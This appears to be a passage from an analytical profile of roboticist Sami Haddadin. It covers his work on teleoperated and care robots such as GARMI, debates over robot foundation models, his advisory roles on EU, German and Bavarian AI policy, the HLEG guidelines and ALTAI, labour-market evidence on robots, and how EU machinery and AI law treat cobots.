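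Engineers can avoid some of this by letting the remote robot do more on its own. Haddadin and Knobbe describe a 2013 experiment in which an operator in Baltimore controlled an arm near Munich over the ordinary internet. The arm recognised its surroundings and suggested likely actions, such as gripping an object, which it then carried out semi-automatically. Related methods tolerate delays of up to 4 seconds by having the operator work with a simulated copy of the remote scene that the system keeps updating.

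For a demonstration in late 2018, Franka Emika linked 25 Panda arms in Munich with 12 in Düsseldorf. One arm was the input device and the other 36 followed it, over distances of up to about 600 kilometres. Haddadin and Knobbe say the connection worked in real time but give no figure for the delay.

### GARMI and the imagined emergency

The robot GARMI combines these ideas. Its designers planned to give it two sensitive arms, a head with several kinds of sensor and a mobile base. Faszination Forschung reported in 2019 that the robot was meant to help people stand up, prepare meals and clear the table, and that doctors were to use it for remote examinations. The Munich institute's branch in Garmisch-Partenkirchen was to develop it.

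The magazine and the 2020 chapter describe plans, and neither reports a trial with older people. In 2021 Tröbinger and colleagues published a system overview of GARMI with what they called first results. Haddadin and Knobbe had listed user acceptance of GARMI as "still to be evaluated".

Their best-known account of GARMI at work is a fictional story about a man called Heinz, who feels unwell after his nap and asks the robot to call a doctor. The doctor questions him remotely, then has GARMI perform an ultrasound scan and an ECG. With help from machine learning, the doctor recognises an emergency and calls the emergency services. Remote control and force-controlled arms make parts of this plausible. The story leaves out difficult cases, such as a poor scan that falsely reassures the doctor, or a patient who has collapsed and cannot call the robot.

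### The challenge from robot foundation models

Other researchers have chosen to train robots on the big data that Haddadin hoped to do without. A robot foundation model is a large neural network trained on recordings of many tasks, often from several types of robot. The most common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements, so nobody has to write a process description first. Haddadin's invention, the Panda arm, helped this approach because it was used to collect the DROID training data.

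Johannsmeier and colleagues argue that tailored programs generally outperform more complex, unspecialised ones, including vision-language-action models, when the task is narrow and strictly specified. To support this, they cite experiments from 2019 and 2020, before vision-language-action models existed, and their own study does not test one. They also write that end-to-end learning, in which a single network turns sensor readings into movement, still struggles with tasks such as insertion. The journal accepted the paper in April 2025, and robot models have improved a great deal since.

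Researchers in robot learning are now working on precise insertion too. *InsertAnything* (2026) aims for a general method that transfers from simulation to real robots, and *From Reach to Insert* (2026) adds touch for assembly with sub-millimetre tolerances. Training in simulation also weakens one of Haddadin's favourite arguments. "Many physical skills cannot be learned through observation alone," he told MBZUAI, comparing them to playing the guitar. He is right that watching is not enough, but a simulated robot can also practise, millions of times, without a physical body.

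His case for touch is stronger. In *Learning Tactile Insertion in the Real World*, Palenicek, Gruner and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a Franka arm to insert objects. They found that tactile feedback generally improved its performance, though they had not yet combined touch with vision. *Towards Tactile Intelligence*, a thesis on learned manipulation, explains that cameras fall short because the robot's own hand often blocks the view and images do not directly show friction, stiffness or force.

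Speed is another reason to keep a control layer fitted to the body. A model that issues 50 commands a second is 20 times slower than the layer that handles collisions, so even a very capable model needs that layer underneath it.

The two approaches can be combined, and Haddadin has worked on this. He co-authored *TacDiffusion*, a method that uses a generative neural network to plan forces and is cited in *From Reach to Insert*. Johannsmeier and colleagues want language models to turn plain instructions into process descriptions. It is still unclear how much structure experts will need to supply by hand, and the 2025 experiments cannot show this.

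### What he has said about humanoids and hype

Haddadin said in the October 2024 talk in Abu Dhabi that "the next phase of AI is the ones with the bodies." His example was SpaceX's catch of a returning rocket with two giant mechanical arms, which Al Khawaldeh described as artificially intelligent. The catch was an impressive feat of guidance and control, but a poor example of robots that learn by touch. Haddadin also described language models and robotics as two sides of his university's research that he wanted to connect.

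He was more cautious in New York the following March. Columbia Engineering's *What Embodied AI Means for Discovery and Humanity*, which covers his keynote and an interview, says, in the university's words rather than his, that robots still lack "a true robot brain". Haddadin said that overcoming the limits of current AI was "a very hard problem" and added, "I see a lot of dogmatism in AI research." He did not say whose dogmatism he meant, so the remark can't be taken as an attack on foundation models.

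Haddadin has favoured humanoid robots, with conditions. In 2020 he and Knobbe called them a promising kind of service robot, but they left Boston Dynamics' Atlas and two other well-known machines out of their comparison on the grounds that service robots should be designed from the start to be safe around people.

He has said little about hype. He comes closest in MBZUAI's 2025 article, which paraphrases him as saying that robotics research often focuses on acrobatic demonstrations that leave basic manipulation unsolved. In his own words, a robot's performance is "nowhere near that of a skilled human in most practical scenarios". He was presenting a manipulation method, so the contrast also favoured his own work.

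In January 2026, his university announced a two-year partnership with Minerva Humanoids to develop humanoid robots for refineries and processing plants (MBZUAI, 2026). The robots are meant to use foundation models to interpret scenes and spoken or written commands. Ivan Laptev, a professor of computer vision, spoke for the university in the announcement, which does not mention Haddadin.

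## What has he said and done about AI policy, regulation and work?

While directing the Munich institute, Haddadin advised the European Commission, the German parliament and the state of Bavaria on AI. These bodies' reports are the joint work of dozens of people, and his own statements on policy are few and short.

### His advisory seats

Haddadin was a member of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018 with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. He stayed until its work ended in July 2020. He also sat on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, where members of parliament and an equal number of outside experts worked from 2018 to 2020 and prepared a report for the whole house.

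The parliamentary groups nominate the experts. The Bundestag's staffing list (*Projektgruppenbesetzung*) places Haddadin on the side of the Social Democrats (SPD), which doesn't show that he belonged to the party. He was apparently in the project group on health and care, which suited his work developing care robots. Faszination Forschung reported in 2019 that he used both seats to discuss his work with ethicists, philosophers and social scientists.

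Bavaria gave Haddadin a bigger role as chairman of its AI Council. The Bavarian State Government's *Staatsregierung etabliert hochkarätig besetzten KI-Rat* (2020) announced the council's first meeting on 22 December 2020. Three ministries had appointed its 21 members from research and business to guide a new state AI agency and advise politicians. At Speinshart monastery in September 2021, the council gave ministers a feasibility study for an AI research and meeting centre. MIRMI's *Bavarian AI Council Sami Haddadin remains chairman* also credits the council with a trade fair format and a "health cloud" that would open Bavarian medical data to researchers.

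According to the same announcement, the science minister had reappointed Haddadin for five more years, and the council had set up working groups on the AI Act and generative AI. The announcement doesn't include their advice. He no longer seems to be chairman. TUM's profile, *Prof. Dr. Sami Haddadin*, uses the past tense for the post, but it still lists him as director of MIRMI, so it is unreliable for dates.

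### What the European group wrote

The HLEG's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared in April 2019. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and they set out seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight: people can supervise the system and overrule it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: it withstands errors and attacks, and has a safe fallback.
3. Privacy and data governance.
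4. Transparency: people can trace its decisions and know that they are dealing with a machine.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
6. Societal and environmental well-being.
7. Accountability: someone can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

The guidelines are voluntary. In June 2019 the group followed them with 33 policy and investment recommendations to the EU and its member states, on matters such as research funding, skills, data and law. It wanted regulation to be stricter where the risk was higher, an approach that later became the basic design of the AI Act. It also urged lawmakers not to make robots legal persons. The European Parliament had raised that possibility in 2017, when it questioned whether increasingly autonomous robots were still mere tools, as Mahler (2024) recounts in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*.

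The third product, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020. It turns the seven requirements into questions that an organisation answers about its own system. The group had tested an earlier version with several hundred organisations and individuals. ALTAI has no pass mark, and no outsider checks the answers.

None of these texts credits a passage to Haddadin. A companion paper on the definition of AI calls robotics "AI in action in the physical world" and gives "embodied AI" as another name for it. That is close to his own view, but the group included other roboticists, such as Raja Chatila, who could equally have written it. The guidelines also state that the members support the overall framework without necessarily agreeing with every sentence, so Haddadin's name on them shows little more than his support for that framework.

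### Two ALTAI questions for a care robot

ALTAI includes a question about whether the organisation has provided a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Suppose a care robot is helping a man out of his chair and carries 300 newtons of his weight. If the button cuts the power, he falls. If the arms switch to a soft spring of 500 newtons per metre, he sinks 60 centimetres before the spring can hold him. The controller could instead supply a constant upward force of 300 newtons, but it would keep pushing after he had found his feet. A safe abort probably means lowering him slowly back onto the seat. The robot has to manage that even when its network connection fails, so the developer needs more than a stop button to answer "yes" honestly.

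Another question is whether users might rely on the system too much, and what the organisation does to prevent it. If a robot that delivers tablets got one delivery in a thousand wrong, a patient receiving four deliveries a day would meet an error about every 250 days, by which time he would probably have stopped checking. A home with 50 such residents would have an error about every five days. The developer could have the robot scan a barcode on each packet, or have nurses check a sample. ALTAI prompts the developer to consider this but doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so it is much less definite than the limits on contact force described earlier.

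### The quarrel over red lines

The sharpest criticism of the guidelines came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the chairman asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and then members from industry and others who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. The published text discusses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger also objected that only people can be trustworthy and that the group had just four ethicists, but he still thought the guidelines were the best document of their kind in the world.

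The guidelines contain an answer to Metzinger's point about trust, because they apply the word to the people and processes around a system as well as to the system itself. The group partly answered his complaint about red lines in its later recommendations of June 2019, which called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals and supported an international moratorium on offensive autonomous weapons. Of his three examples, the AI Act now prohibits only social scoring. It exempts military systems and has no general ban on AI that people cannot control.

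### Ethicists in the development team

In 2020 Haddadin co-authored *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*, a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Stuart McLennan was the first of its eight authors and the ethicist Alena Buyx, who also joined the Bavarian AI Council, was the last. They proposed that ethicists work within development teams from the planning stage, so they can raise problems while the design can still be changed.

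An ethicist who attends the first design meetings for a care robot can ask whether it needs a colour camera in the bedroom or could manage with a depth sensor that doesn't record faces. If an ethics committee asks the same question after the robot's head is built, the engineers may have to redesign it. But an ethicist who depends on the project for a salary and has become friends with the engineers may find it hard to recommend stopping. The comment proposes embedding ethicists but doesn't test whether they lead to better products.

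### Rules against harm, and fear as an adviser

Haddadin's clearest call for regulation is at the end of his chapter with Knobbe. Haddadin and Knobbe write that the responsibility that comes with machine intelligence "should not be underestimated". They want "framework conditions" that prohibit people from exploiting the technology in ways that harm individuals or humanity as a whole.

This is a call for prohibitions, which goes further than a call for voluntary ethics. But most people would support the sentence as it stands, since it doesn't specify which uses to prohibit or who would enforce the ban, and "detriment" could cover anything from a robot weapon to a factory closure.

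Discussing people's reservations about robots, Haddadin told Faszination Forschung that "we should not be afraid" and called fear "the worst of all advisers", perhaps even the most dangerous. He was not assessing the risks of highly advanced AI. He also said researchers have to find out what people want and will accept.

In a TUM alumni profile, he said it was important to take existing fears seriously and to counter them with information and first-hand experience. This was one purpose of his "roboterfabrik", where school pupils and apprentices try out robots. Trying a robot can show someone that its arm yields when pushed, but it helps less with a packer's fear of losing her job, because that fear is about what her employer will do with the robot.

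### Will robots replace people at work?

Haddadin said in the TUM profile, "For me, robots are intelligent toolboxes for people." He added that they support people "but will never replace them". In Faszination Forschung's paraphrase, he expects machines to take over tiresome and dangerous tasks, care workers to have time for more demanding care, and factory workers to exchange monotonous jobs for meaningful ones.

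If "replace" means taking over jobs that people used to do, the evidence is against him, at least for industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American regions with different exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

Germany did better. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that robots had no effect on total employment in German regions between 1994 and 2014, because new jobs in business services offset those lost in manufacturing. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a new occupation. The losses fell on young people, whom factories no longer hired. This is close to Haddadin's view that work changes instead of disappearing, but those young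 people might still say that robots had replaced them.

His optimism has the most support in the care sector. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses in these homes earned less per month, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts. Many of the robots only monitored residents, so the study is weak evidence about robots with arms. All three studies use data from before robots could learn in the way Haddadin wants.

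Haddadin and Knobbe expect cheap, flexible robots to bring production home, which they say "will eliminate the need to exploit developing countries" and free humanity from slavery. But losing a badly paid job to a robot abroad doesn't in itself make someone better off. Marius Faber found in *Robots and reshoring* (2020) that American robots reduced employment in Mexico. Haddadin and Knobbe's chapter doesn't discuss how people who lose such work would earn a living.

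### How EU law treats a cobot

The two EU laws that matter most for a cobot are the Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation covers machine safety and will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that keeps a product safe if an outside body must assess the product. Until 2026, a cobot with such a system would have had to meet the technical requirements of both laws.

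The European Union changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. In exchange, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The treatment of a cobot depends on what its software does:

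| Software in the cobot | Treatment after the amendment |
|---|---|
| Stops the arm when a joint torque passes a fixed threshold | Ordinary machinery rules, with no outside assessment on account of AI |
| Detects people by self-evolving machine learning and stops the arm | Outside assessment, plus the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |
| Reads the emotions of workers | The AI Act bans it, except for medical or safety reasons |

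The collision detection on Haddadin's arms belongs in the first row because it compares a calculated torque with a fixed limit. A camera system that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes is harder to place. Mahler notes that the regulation does not define how behaviour "evolves", so it is debatable whether a frozen network counts.

The regulation also complicates Haddadin's plan to let robots share skills. He and Knobbe want robots to learn from a common pool and users to download abilities from an app store, but a self-evolving machine must stay within the task and movement space that its manufacturer assessed. Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and may fit it with a new arm or hand. A robot assessed for sorting boxes might then learn to cut cloth, using a blade that the assessment didn't cover. Future technical standards will have to settle who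 reassesses it.

The machinery rules also require manufacturers to consider psychological stress, not only injury, so a tall robot that frightens patients could be a problem even if it never touches them. Self-evolving robots must explain their planned actions in a way their operators can understand. Other laws can apply alongside the machinery rules. For example, a care robot that performs ultrasound scans may also fall under medical-device law.

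The amendment spares manufacturers a second set of requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, and cautions that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes. According to *Physical AI*, a June 2026 overview by the law firm CMS, the EU had not yet officially recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the robot safety standard. A manufacturer that follows that edition therefore doesn't get the legal presumption that its robot complies.

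### Objections from other roboticists

Esben Østergaard, who co-founded the Danish cobot maker Universal Robots, opposed both laws while they were still proposals. Oitzman (2021), in *Esben Østergaard*, quotes him as saying that the Machinery Directive's approach "is sufficient" and that the problem lay in governance. He wanted authorities to make sure that products on the market comply with existing law. The 2026 amendment removes some of the duplication but does nothing about weak enforcement. His case is less convincing for robots that keep learning after they are sold, because a single check before sale cannot cover what they learn later.

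Searches in German and English found no statement by Haddadin on the AI Act, European technological sovereignty or losing control of advanced AI. The Bavarian cabinet decided in October 2025 to seek a temporary suspension of the EU's AI rules, according to the Bavarian State Government's *Bayern fordert Moratorium bei EU-KI-Regelung* (2025). Haddadin was working in Abu Dhabi by then, and his earlier chairmanship of the AI council is not evidence that he agreed with the decision.

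He has been patriotic and general about competitiveness. In the TUM profile, he hoped that robotics and AI would take root in Germany as digitalisation had in Silicon Valley, and he saw no need to fear rising nations. As council chairman, he wanted "AI Made in Bavaria" to set the international standard. In the Bavarian State Government's *Präsenz-Kickoff für Bayerischen KI-Rat* (2021), he promised to help shape the state's strategy responsibly and put people at the centre. A chairman is expected to say such things at a launch, and they don't specify which companies he would subsidise or which imports he would restrict.

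Others in European robotics have become more worried. Bernd Liepert, president of the association euRobotics, called in 2025 for European autonomy in supply chains, software and production, according to van der Hoeven's *Report from Stuttgart*. Science|Business' *Viewpoint* (2026) says that Europe is losing market share and expertise, and that ownership of important robotics companies has moved abroad. DLR, Haddadin's former employer, sees opportunity as well as danger. Its *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026) suggests that AI-based robotics could grow within 10 to 15 years into an industry like today's car industry.
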